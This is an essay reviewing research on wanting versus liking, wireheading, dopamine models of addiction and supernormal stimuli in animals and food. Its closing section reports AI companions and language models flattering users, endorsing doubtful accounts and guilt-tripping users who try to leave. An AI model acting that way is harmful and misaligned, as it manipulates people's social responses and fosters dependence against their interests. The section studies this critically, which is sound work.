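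The clearest case of compulsion is a 48-year-old woman whom Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. She had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain, and found that it could also produce erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back. The sensations never led to orgasm, and came with underlying anxiety and extreme thirst. She apparently got some pleasure from the stimulation, but far too little to explain her behavior, and she wanted to stop.

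*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. Electrodes implanted in his nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain that is involved in reward, stimulated it continuously. As his doctors tried higher voltages, he reported feeling happier, until the happiness was almost too much for him. They chose a more moderate setting. The next day he asked them to turn it up a little because he wanted to be a bit happier over the next few weeks, but they refused.

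This man was not pressing anything. He described how he felt at each setting, found the highest one excessive, and made a polite request, which doesn't look like craving. Some of his happiness may have been relief from anxiety, but a hedonist would count that too. His case suggests that stimulating some parts of the brain can make a person feel good, while the woman's suggests that stimulating others can produce an urge much stronger than the enjoyment would explain. Each case involves a single patient whom doctors wrote up for being unusual, so we can't infer how often either effect occurs.

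### Wanting without liking

Berridge, who with Nesse described drugs as falsely signaling a gain in fitness, has spent decades trying to separate wanting from liking in the laboratory. He could not measure liking by how hard an animal works for a reward, so he used facial expressions. Newborn babies lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and rats make similar movements. Researchers drip a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, film its face and count the licks and gapes. The rat does nothing to obtain the solution, so the count does not depend on its motivation to seek food.

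The faces depend on more than sweetness. A rat that got sick after drinking something sweet will gape at it the next time, although the taste is the same.

The early experiments concerned dopamine, a chemical messenger that many researchers in the 1980s thought was responsible for pleasure. Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, even with food in front of them, and the researchers had to feed them by tube to keep them alive. Yet they still licked their lips at sugar just as they had before. Mice with a mutation that gives them extra dopamine run to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions than normal mice, but they don't lick their lips any more than normal mice when they taste it.

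In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein ran an experiment closer to wireheading, using rats that ate greedily whenever current passed through an electrode in the hypothalamus. If the current worked by making food taste better, the rats should have made positive faces at sugar more often while the current was on. They didn't, and if anything they made negative faces more often.

However, pleasure has its own chemistry. Opioids injected into a small part of the nucleus accumbens make rats lick their lips more when they taste sugar, and researchers have found a few other "hotspots" like it. These hotspots are small compared with the circuits for wanting, which may be why brain stimulation often produces an urge but rarely intense pleasure.

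Some writers draw a stronger conclusion. *Are wireheads happy?*, an essay by the blogger Yvain, warns that someone who found a black-market surgeon to wirehead them would "end up not even being happy", only very keen to keep the circuit running. The warning is fair for the usual electrode sites, but it depends on where surgeons put the wire, and Yvain allows that the probe could go in a different part of the brain. Nobody has built the pure-pleasure electrode that philosophers imagine, though the German patient suggests it may not be far-fetched.

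Drugs differ in the same way. Heroin acts on opioid receptors, including those in the hotspots, so there is no reason to doubt users who say the first injections felt marvellous. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated use makes the wanting system over-responsive to the drug and to anything associated with it, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. An experiment by Richard Lamb and colleagues (1991) shows what this could look like. Five men who had been addicted to opioids could get an injection by pressing a lever thousands of times. They kept pressing for a dose of morphine so low that they reported no effect from it, but not for a placebo.

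### Rats that sought out a painful rod

If wanting and liking are separate, it should be possible to make an animal want something it doesn't like at all. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tried this with a metal rod that gave an electric shock to any rat that touched it.

The researchers first used a virus to make neurons respond to light in the central amygdala, a region that helps give things motivational importance. A laser then shone into the amygdala through an optical fibre whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. The laser had no effect on the neurons of control rats, which touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Many also kicked bedding over it, as rats do with a threat.

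The stimulated rats averaged five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock as the controls did, but returned to sniff the rod within seconds or minutes. Most of them chewed it and were shocked in the mouth. When the researchers put a block in the way, all five rats tested climbed over it to reach the rod. Rats also worked to hear a sound they had previously heard near the rod.

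Warlow and colleagues tested whether the rats put up with the shocks because the laser felt good. They let the rats turn the laser on without a shock by touching a metal spout, and only 7 of 29 did so with any enthusiasm. The rats also weren't drawn to a dummy rod that came with the laser but gave no shock. So the shock seems to have contributed to the attraction. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the laser magnifies whatever motivational response the brain is already having, and a harmless piece of metal provokes no response to magnify. They distinguish between wanting what hurts and wanting to be hurt. Some rats held a paw back from the rod for a moment, as though trying to avoid the shock, before curiosity led them to touch it.

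Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found that stimulating only the neurons that carry a particular dopamine receptor was enough to reproduce the effect. The stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, compared with 1.75 for the controls. This time, about 60 percent of the stimulated rats also worked for the laser alone, some over a thousand times, which weakens the claim that the laser itself had no appeal.

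It probably isn't the whole explanation, because rats that would not work for the laser still took almost as many shocks as those that would. Also, the laser came on when a rat was within two centimetres of the rod, so a rat that only wanted the laser could have sat next to the rod without touching it, but none did.

The laser might also have dulled the pain. The flinches are only weak evidence against this, because a flinch is a reflex and people can flinch at things that barely hurt. Warlow and colleagues found better evidence in a different test, in which a tone warned rats of a shock they could not avoid. The laser made the rats freeze for longer when they heard the tone, whereas a painkiller should have made them less afraid.

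These rats are a problem for simple desire theories of well-being. A stimulated rat wants to reach the rod, climbs over a block, and succeeds. If getting what one wants makes life go well, the rat is doing well. Most desire theorists would answer that an urge that works against an animal's interests isn't the kind of desire they meant, and they could say the same of Portenoy's patient, who asked her family to take the device away. They then need a way to tell urges from desires that doesn't rely on whether the result is good for her. Hedonists can more easily deny that the rat is doing well, because it gets shocks and no visible pleasure.

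### Doubts about the distinction

The weakest part of this research is its use of rats' facial reactions to measure pleasure. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren showed that rats still lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the rest of the brain. Few people think a brainstem alone enjoys sugar. Berridge accepts this, and puts "liking" in quotation marks to mean a basic reaction that may or may not come with a conscious feeling. The caution is sensible, but it limits what the experiments can show about bliss, because a hedonist cares about the feeling. A rat could in principle feel wonderful during stimulation without showing any facial reaction.

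With human subjects, researchers can both record facial expressions and ask people what they feel. Korb and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine, a drug that blocks opioids, or a placebo, and then offered them sweet drinks and gentle strokes on the arm. Both drugs reduced people's effort to get the drinks, but not the strokes. Only the opioid blocker reduced their smiles when they received a reward they liked, as Berridge's theory predicts. But neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. Either the ratings were too coarse to detect a small change, or in people too, facial expressions can change without a change in feeling.

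A 2019 study of music fits the theory badly. Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people a drug that increases dopamine, a drug that reduces its effects, and a placebo, on separate days. People enjoyed music more on the first drug and less on the second. Perhaps the pleasure of a song, unlike that of sugar, consists largely of anticipating what comes next, and dopamine affects it through wanting. That is plausible, but if some pleasures consist partly of wanting, then wanting and pleasure are harder to separate than the work on sugar suggests.

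Other researchers doubt that dopamine produces wanting. Saunders and Robinson (2012), in *The role of dopamine in the accumbens core*, describe two views. One is that bursts of dopamine teach animals what predicts a reward. The other is that animals can learn this without dopamine, which instead makes the predictive cues attractive. The two views are hard to tell apart because an animal usually becomes attracted to a cue as it learns about it. The debate continues, and *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) supports the learning view.

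The two accounts predict different behavior in wireheads when the current stops. If dopamine only drives learning, a rat presses the lever because it has learned that pressing is valuable, and that learned value should outlast the current for a while. If dopamine creates wanting immediately, the attraction should end when the current does. Nguyen and Berridge turned off the laser on the fourth day, and the rats in which it had stimulated a single type of neuron touched the rod less than 15 percent as often as before. The attraction returned when the laser was turned on again on the fifth day. This looks much more like immediate wanting, at least for this part of the amygdala. Learned values may still explain other cases, and the best-known theory of addiction as faulty learning relies on them entirely.

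### Addiction as an error that never goes away

The theory starts from a way of learning by trial and error. The learner keeps an estimate, *V*, of how much reward to expect from its present situation. It then moves to a new situation, where it receives a reward *r* and expects a further *V′* from there on. The reward prediction error, δ, is the gap between what it found and what it expected:

δ = γ(*r* + *V′*) − *V*

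The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes delayed rewards count for less. The learner adds a fraction of δ to its estimate, *V*. If the outcome is better than expected, δ is positive and the estimate rises. Once the estimate is right, δ is zero and learning stops.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the prediction error δ. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that 55 to 80 percent of the recorded neurons fired more when a reward was a surprise, did not change their firing when the monkey fully expected it, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive.

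Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expects it. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what this would do to the learner. He added a surge, *D*, that no amount of learning can cancel:

δ = max(γ(*r* + *V′*) − *V* + *D*, *D*)

The "max" means that δ is the larger of the two values, so it can never fall below *D*. In this example, the learner adds a tenth of δ to its estimate each time, and γ is set to 1 to ignore delay. Food gives a reward of 1. The drug gives no reward and leads to nothing further, so *r* and *V′* are both 0, but it causes a surge of 0.5. Each use of the drug therefore adds 0.05 to its estimated value, for ever. The last column of the table shows the result with the surge but without the floor.

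| Times experienced | Value of food | Value of drug | Value of drug without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |

The learned value of food levels off at 1. The drug's value reaches that level after 20 uses and exceeds it on the next, although the drug has never given the user anything. Without the floor, the surge would act like an ordinary reward of 0.5, and the learner would always prefer food. The theory therefore depends on whether real drugs have such a floor.

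In his own simulations, Redish gave the drug a normal reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. With the learning rate used above, the drug's value would reach 1 after about 36 uses, much as food's would, and would then need another 400 uses to reach 2. This is meant to resemble how some people use a drug casually for a long time before they find they can't stop.

Redish stresses that δ "is not equivalent to pleasure" and says that the values in the model are closer to wanting than to liking, so an addict of this kind needn't enjoy the drug. The account also makes precise the idea that a drug sends a false signal. Here the signal is false about the learner's own predictions instead of its fitness, because the brain keeps registering the drug as "better than expected" however well the user knows what to expect.

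The theory explains several features of addiction. In the simulations, raising the price reduced drug use about half as steeply as it reduced the use of natural rewards. A large enough alternative reward could still lead the learner to choose it over the drug, as happens when clinics offer patients vouchers for staying off cocaine, but that reward had to increase as the drug's value rose. Redish did not think the value really rises without limit, since the body adapts to drugs. He showed that a version of the model in which dopamine gradually loses its effect gives similar results.

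### Testing the floor

Redish also made a prediction that would be surprising if the theory were false. Suppose a rat has learned that a light means food, and the experimenter then adds a tone to the light before the food. The rat learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the food, so δ is zero. Psychologists call this blocking. With a drug, δ should never fall below *D*, so the rat should learn about the tone as well, and blocking should fail.

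Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested whether blocking occurs in rats that give themselves cocaine. It did, just as it does with food. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested a related consequence. If the prediction error δ is always positive, a smaller dose than expected should still raise the value of the lever that delivered it, only more slowly. But the rats pressed less when the dose was smaller than expected, so δ can evidently be negative with cocaine.

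These results count against the theory as Redish first stated it. A revised version, *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), adds a baseline that rises with long-term use, against which the brain judges each new reward, and it allows for blocking. With these changes, the model fits the evidence but no longer makes the original theory's most distinctive prediction.

A different defence is that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, note that cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but tends to quieten the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine makes them fire in bursts. They trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine, then measured the share of each rat's lever presses that went to the lever that turned on the added cue. With food, blocking reduced this share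 from 69 to 59 percent. Nicotine showed no such reduction, with a share of 57 percent in the rats that should have shown blocking and 55 percent in those that should not.

Jaffe and colleagues conclude that nicotine escapes blocking, but their comparison group doesn't support this. The nicotine rats in that group did not reliably score above 50 percent, the score expected with no preference, so there was no reliable learning for blocking to prevent. The seven rats that responded most to the first nicotine cue did seem to learn about the second, with a share of 74 percent. That is suggestive, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only seven rats, selected for their high scores.

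Stimulating dopamine neurons directly, without a drug, supports the theory better but also raises a new difficulty. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, such stimulation does undo blocking. An artificial burst can therefore teach an animal something even when it has nothing left to learn about the natural reward. The same paper reports that monkeys come to prefer a picture followed by juice and stimulation to one followed by the same juice alone. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and some keep pressing even when each press also shocks their feet.

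It is less clear what an animal learns from the dopamine burst. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers triggered bursts while rats were learning which events follow which. The rats learned what each cue led to, whether food or another cue of no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. If dopamine usually works this way, a rat that has learned about a drug cue expects the drug, and how much it wants the drug is a separate question.

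If the theory is right, dopamine neurons should respond more and more strongly to a cue for a drug, until they respond to it more than to cues for food and water. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*. They recorded from single neurons in rats that had learned one tone for sugar and another for remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid. The rats would work harder for the drug than for the sugar, yet the same neurons responded about equally to both tones. A second experiment compared water with water plus the drug, so that the drug option was clearly worth more. Most of the rats that had received the drug reacted more eagerly to its cue, but again their neurons showed little sign of responding more strongly to it.

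In rats with a history of opioids, the neurons fired more at rest, in response to nearly every cue and when plain water arrived. One rat took as much of the drug as the others but didn't become especially keen on the drug's cue, and its neurons fired like those of rats that had never had opioids. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids amplify the response to rewards in general, at least in places where the animal has taken the drug. This would also help explain why rats that can choose freely often prefer a modest amount of food to a drug, which they shouldn't do if the drug's value rose with every dose.

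The finding covers only one opioid and male rats, and the results could differ for cocaine. Redish was right that, after training, cocaine and the cue that signals it each produce their own burst of dopamine in rats, whereas an expected natural reward produces a burst only at the cue. But there is now more evidence against than for the idea that the drug's value keeps rising above that of everything else.

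*Disordered gambling* objects that the theory implies only drugs can cause addiction, because only a drug can force dopamine up from within. A slot machine delivers no drug, yet some gamblers keep playing long after they have stopped enjoying it, and lose their homes.

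## Whether superstimuli exploit evolved preferences

Superstimuli exaggerate something people evolved to respond to. Candy bars are one example, and slot machines may keep people playing because they are another. The idea comes from twentieth-century experiments on birds, fish and insects, which support it fairly well, though less neatly than textbooks suggest. It is less clear that superstimuli explain why people overeat.

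### Gull chicks and the red rod

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates a meal. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen held cardboard gull heads in front of young chicks and counted their pecks. He thought innate behaviour responds to only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. His paper *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) gives the example of a robin that attacks a tuft of red breast feathers but ignores a stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown.

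The tuft shows only that a crude copy can work. A supernormal stimulus has to draw a stronger response than the natural object. Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported one in 1950, a thin red rod with three white rings near the tip. It looked little like a gull, yet chicks pecked at it more than at a model head.

Tinbergen's best-known result is that chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours, but his original counts favoured black. He blamed this on having shown the red model more often than the rest, and he later adjusted the numbers. He also came to describe an experiment in which he showed every model equally often, but he never ran it. According to Machteld (2013), who examined the data sheets, they stayed in Leiden when Tinbergen moved to Oxford.

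Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the old models. When they showed red more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it and it did not rank first. When they showed all the models equally often, the chicks preferred red, so Tinbergen was right about their preference, although he had reported evidence he didn't have.

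These doubts concern the colour of the spot, not the rod. Ross-Smith (2009) points out in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* that Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical tests on the rod either. She tested the rod on chicks of a closely related species that had hatched in an incubator and never seen an adult gull. The table gives their average number of pecks in 30 seconds.

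| Test | Chicks | Striped red rod | Ordinary model head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod against heads seen from the side and from below | 31 | 21.7 | 17.1 |
| Rod against heads with one of its features | 22 | 20.9 | 10.4 |
| Rod against heads with three of its features | 22 | 22.0 | 20.1 |

The difference in the last test was small enough to be due to chance. Ross-Smith suggests that a series of very attractive models may have excited the chicks so much that they pecked hard at everything. So the effect is real, but it ranges from doubling the normal response to barely changing it, depending on what else the chicks have seen.

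The second test also shows which features matter. Adding white stripes to an ordinary head increased pecks by 6.7, and making the bill red increased them by 3.5. Doubling the bill's length added 0.6, and making it thin added 0.1. These increases total about 11, close to the 10.5-peck difference between the complete rod and the ordinary head. Tinbergen had described this additive effect in other animals and called it heterogeneous summation.

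The stripes matter most, which is odd because an exaggerated bill should exaggerate a feature of real bills, and no adult of this species has white stripes on its bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod looked like a parent's bill seen from below, but Ross-Smith's model of the underside of a head drew only 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary side view did.

Ross-Smith prefers the idea that the chicks mistake the rod for food. Parents often feed small chicks worms and little fish, which can be thin, reddish and banded. In an earlier experiment by Michael Conover and Don Miller, chicks peeped at model heads, as they do near a parent, but pecked vigorously at rods in near silence. If she is right, this famous superstimulus imitates a worm more than it exaggerates a parent. It would still exploit an evolved preference, but the preference would be for food. She also allows that the preference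 may be an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

### Big eggs, long fish and beer bottles

Eggs are a simpler example, because the exaggerated feature is size. A gull that finds an egg just outside its nest will usually roll it back in. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, made about 200 fake eggs and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Gulls ignored flat eggs and disliked square ones but would work hard to retrieve a big one with rounded corners, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. Baerends and Rudi Drent's group worked on herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. Ruwet (1999) explains in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* that they gave each bird a choice between two dummy eggs, which tests preference more directly than counting responses to one object at a time.

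Within the natural range of egg sizes, a preference for large eggs does no harm. Ross-Smith cites evidence that chicks from larger eggs are bigger and in better condition. Size is therefore a reasonable proxy for a healthy chick, though it fails when the egg is a giant wooden one.

Fish show something similar when they choose mates. *Mate choice and the supernormality effect in female sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)* (Rowland, 1989) describes an experiment in which two dummy males moved in circles, roughly as a courting male swims. Females followed the larger dummy more, although it was 25 percent longer than the largest males in their population. They did not ignore the smaller one, so their preference was not all-or-nothing.

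An exaggerated bill spot can mislead adult gulls about a mate's condition. The spot's red color depends on pigments from the gull's diet, so a large, bright spot is usually a sign of good condition. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged the spot on one parent in each of a group of yellow-legged gull pairs. The other parent doubled its effort at feeding the chicks, even though the enlarged spot did not reflect its mate's actual condition.

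The jewel beetle case makes the best story but is the weakest evidence. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. After finding several such males, they put four of the short brown bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted them in all. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that none of the six left until the researchers removed them, and that a male elsewhere clung to his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

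Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflected from small bumps on it attracted the beetles, but they did not test these features separately. Nor did they offer males a choice between a bottle and a live female, so the observation shows that males can mistake a bottle for a female, but not that they find it more attractive. Gwynne says in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that males can risk an occasional mistake because they use few resources to produce sperm. But Rentz recalled that ants dragged beetles off the bottles and left pieces of them on the ground.

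### Why the strongest response can lie beyond the real thing

Psychologists found a similar effect, called peak shift, in animals they had trained. If a pigeon gets food for pecking at a 10-centimetre line but not an 8-centimetre one, it often ends up pecking most at a line slightly longer than 10 centimetres, although no such line has ever brought it food.

The traditional explanation is that the bird learns two things. Reward makes it inclined to peck at lines near 10, and the lack of reward makes it disinclined to peck at lines near 8. Both tendencies spread to similar lines, getting weaker with distance. As an invented example, let the response to a line of length *x* be

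*R*(*x*) = 10e^(−(*x* − 10)²/8) − 6e^(−(*x* − 8)²/8)

The first term is the effect of reward and the second is the effect of going without it.

| Length of line (cm) | Effect of reward | Effect of no reward | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 11 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The curve starts near zero at the unrewarded line, is still climbing at the rewarded one, and peaks a little beyond it before falling. The bird prefers 11 to 10 because 11 is almost as close to the rewarded line and further from the unrewarded one.

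Real preferences seem to have limits, unlike those of the imaginary rat in Scientific American's *Extreme Function*, which learns to choose rectangles over squares and then prefers shapes more the more rectangular they are. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, call peak shift "directional, but limited". Ross-Smith's chicks pecked 13.3 times at red rods 1 millimetre thick, 18.6 times at 3 millimetres, but only 15.7 times at 12 millimetres. Most people would likewise rather eat a biscuit than a bowl of sugar.

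Subtracting one curve from another doesn't fully explain the shift either. On this account, the shift should be larger when the two training stimuli are closer together. But in *Generalization of color by chickens*, chicks trained to tell very similar colours apart showed a smaller shift than chicks trained on an easier distinction.

The gull chicks in the incubator had learned nothing about bills, so peak shift in the strict sense can't explain their pecking. But natural selection can produce much the same response curve. Suppose one kind of gull prefers larger eggs only up to a length of 8 centimetres, while another prefers them up to 20. If every egg in the colony is about 7 centimetres long, the two kinds behave identically and raise the same number of chicks, so selection can't remove the second preference. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments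 on peak shift and supernormal stimulation and found no difference in principle between the two.

Whether a preference is learned or innate still matters in practice, because an animal may be able to unlearn a learned preference within its lifetime, but changing an innate one can take many generations.

### From gulls to candy bars

In 2007, Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* applied the idea to people. Its examples include candy bars, advertising that uses make-up and photo editing to create a woman more beautiful than any real one, and video games with steadily rising scores and challenges that are hard but not quite impossible. By then, at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest. Yudkowsky expects makers to keep competing past the point of harm, because a game that is 5 percent more addictive might take half of a rival's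 customers.

His explanation of why people don't refuse is now less well supported. He says that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy, but large attempts to replicate the experiments behind that claim have mostly found little or no effect. Readers of the essay also pointed out that people can avoid temptation in advance. One had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he expected to become addicted to it. If enough people do the same, a game that becomes too addictive loses customers.

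Deirdre Barrett goes further in The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli*, arguing that instincts which once drew attention to rare necessities now lead people into harm, and that superstimuli are driving forces behind obesity, television and video game addiction, and the wars of the past century. She counts diatribes about menacing enemies as superstimuli. Propaganda may plausibly exaggerate threats people evolved to fear, but wars also have causes such as territory and alliances, and nobody has measured a response to propaganda the way Tinbergen counted pecks. Food is a better test of the idea because researchers can control what people are served and weigh what they leave.

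### A month of free meals

In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published a trial in which 20 adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks eating ultra-processed food, made largely from industrial ingredients, and two weeks eating unprocessed food. The researchers matched the meals for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and told participants to eat as much as they liked. Participants ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while they lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet.

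The participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so the result fits the superstimulus account less well than it first appears to. Price and convenience can't explain why people ate more, because the meals were free and cooked for them.

That is a problem for the view that ultra-processed food hijacks pleasure. On this view, the food exaggerates the tastes people evolved to enjoy, so they enjoy it more and therefore eat more. If they don't enjoy it more, the view fails to explain why they eat more, and there is no extra pleasure to call counterfeit.

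One reply is that the ratings were too crude. People may judge a frozen dinner against other frozen dinners and a salad against other salads, and so give both the same score. Or the foods may differ in how much people want them rather than in how much people like them, as in the experiments on dopamine.

A more ordinary explanation is that the food was easy to eat quickly. People on the ultra-processed diet took in about 17 more kilocalories per minute. Excluding drinks, their food also had nearly twice as many calories per gram, because the researchers had put much of the added fibre into drinks. Suppose a person takes 15 minutes to notice that they are full. Eating 17 kilocalories a minute faster would then add 255 kilocalories to the meal, and two such meals a day would account for the whole difference. Real eating is more complicated, but the example shows that someone could overeat by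 this much without any unusual pleasure or craving. If this explanation is right, people overeat soft, calorie-dense food because they eat it faster than their evolved sense of fullness can respond, rather than because it exploits an evolved preference.

Samuel Dicken and colleagues at University College London published a longer trial in 2025. They assigned 55 overweight adults in England to eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one, in random order, and delivered the food to their homes. Both diets followed official healthy-eating guidelines. Participants lost about 2 percent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 percent on the ultra-processed one. They also reported a greater improvement in their control over cravings on the minimally processed diet.

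The cravings result gives some support to the explanation based on wanting, although people knew which food they were eating. The weight loss counts against the simplest version of the superstimulus story, because a diet of factory-made food that met the guidelines led these people to eat less than usual. Neither trial let people choose between the diets. The trials measured how much people ate of the food they were given, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about what people pick from the shelf.

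### How animals catch a fake

Some animals also detect whether a stimulus provides the benefit it signals. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues studied mice with a mutation that left them unable to taste sweetness. The mice drank sugar water on one side of a cage and plain water on the other, on different days, and came to prefer the sugar side. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, produced no such preference.

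In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues traced the gut signal that leads mice to prefer sugar to a sweetener. Ordinary mice given a choice between the two drank similar amounts of both at first, but within two days they drank almost only sugar. Sensors in the gut detect glucose and send a signal along the vagus nerve to the brainstem. When the researchers silenced the brainstem cells that receive this signal, the mice did not develop the preference.

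So the tongue is easy to fool, but the gut is harder. This limits the effect of the sweetener, which looked at first like the purest imitation of an evolved reward. But the gut also relies on a proxy. Mice come to prefer a chemical relative of glucose that they cannot burn for energy, because it activates the same gut sensor.

The gut's check for sugar doesn't protect anyone from candy, because candy contains real sugar. If people have the same system, as seems likely, the gut signals to the brain that a candy bar is as good as its taste suggests.

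When a fake turns up often enough, selection can favor animals that reject it. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the host loses most or all of its own brood. In the 1980s Nick Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs into the nests of meadow pipits and wagtails. Birds in Britain, where cuckoos breed, rejected odd-looking eggs more often than birds of the same species in Iceland, where cuckoos don't breed.

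Learning also plays a part. Arnon Lotem and colleagues found that young great reed warblers in Japan accepted more foreign eggs than older birds, apparently because a bird has to learn what its own eggs look like. But a bird can learn from the wrong example, and Lotem calculated that hosts would do badly if they learned to recognise their chicks in the same way. A pair whose first nest held only a young cuckoo would learn to treat cuckoos as their own and reject their own chicks from then on.

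Many birds that throw out cuckoo eggs will still feed a cuckoo chick several times their size. Rebecca Kilner and colleagues found that the chick's rapid calls sound like a whole brood of young reed warblers, and that reed warbler parents bring it roughly as much food as they would bring to a brood of four. Biologists often call the chick a superstimulus, but this finding is more modest, since the parents are feeding at the normal rate for the number of chicks they seem to hear.

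Tinbergen describes how experience can make animals harder to fool. A male cichlid fish reared alone will court a silvery ball. A male reared among other fish ignores even an accurate dummy and courts only live females, because experience has made his innate response much more selective. Tinbergen's incubator chicks and Ross-Smith's had no such experience. Experiments on naive animals show evolved responses before learning has corrected them, so they probably make adults look easier to fool than they are.

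### Companions that never get tired

Most people who chat with artificial companions have spent their lives among real people, so they are not naive in this way, but they can still become attached. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the brain responding to being liked and understood much as it does to material rewards. They argue that for people to treat a machine socially, it need only give social cues, such as jokes or greetings, and seem to be the source of what it says, whereas a telephone only relays someone else's words.

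A few human-like features can be enough to trigger a social response. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write the simple chatbot ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. ELIZA resembles the robin's tuft of feathers, a crude object with one or two of the right features. It was not a superstimulus, because it wasn't better company than a person.

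Modern AI companions come closer to being superstimuli. Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and noticed that it would "never get tired" and never reply more slowly. They also report early figures showing that users of the companion service Character AI spent four times as long in conversations as users of ChatGPT. But long use alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because people also spend a long time with good friends.

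Flattery is the clearest candidate for exaggeration, because researchers can compare it with a human baseline. According to Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, language models endorse users' doubtful accounts of events far more often than people do. Developers train the models partly on ratings of which reply people prefer, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. A user who likes moderate agreement from friends therefore gets more of it from a model than a friend would give. This is peak shift, with a company in the role of the pigeon's trainer.

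Anderson and colleagues also cite experiments in which flattering models made people more dependent on them and less willing to act for the good of others, and a trial in which people readily took a model's personal advice but their well-being did not improve. This is the right kind of evidence because it compares the attraction with the benefit. But it concerns flattery and advice, and companionship may be different. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found, in experiments published in 2025, that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The comparison covered only short periods, but a product that relieves loneliness delivers at least part of what it offers.

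A second study by De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. More than a third of the replies applied emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. These replies kept people in the conversation longer, more out of curiosity and annoyance than enjoyment. They exploit evolved social responses but, like the hospital meals, provide no extra pleasure.

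Feeds that rank posts by how likely people are to react to them have had similar results. Smitha Milli and colleagues reported in 2025 that Twitter's ranking showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards the other political side than a chronological feed did. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected.

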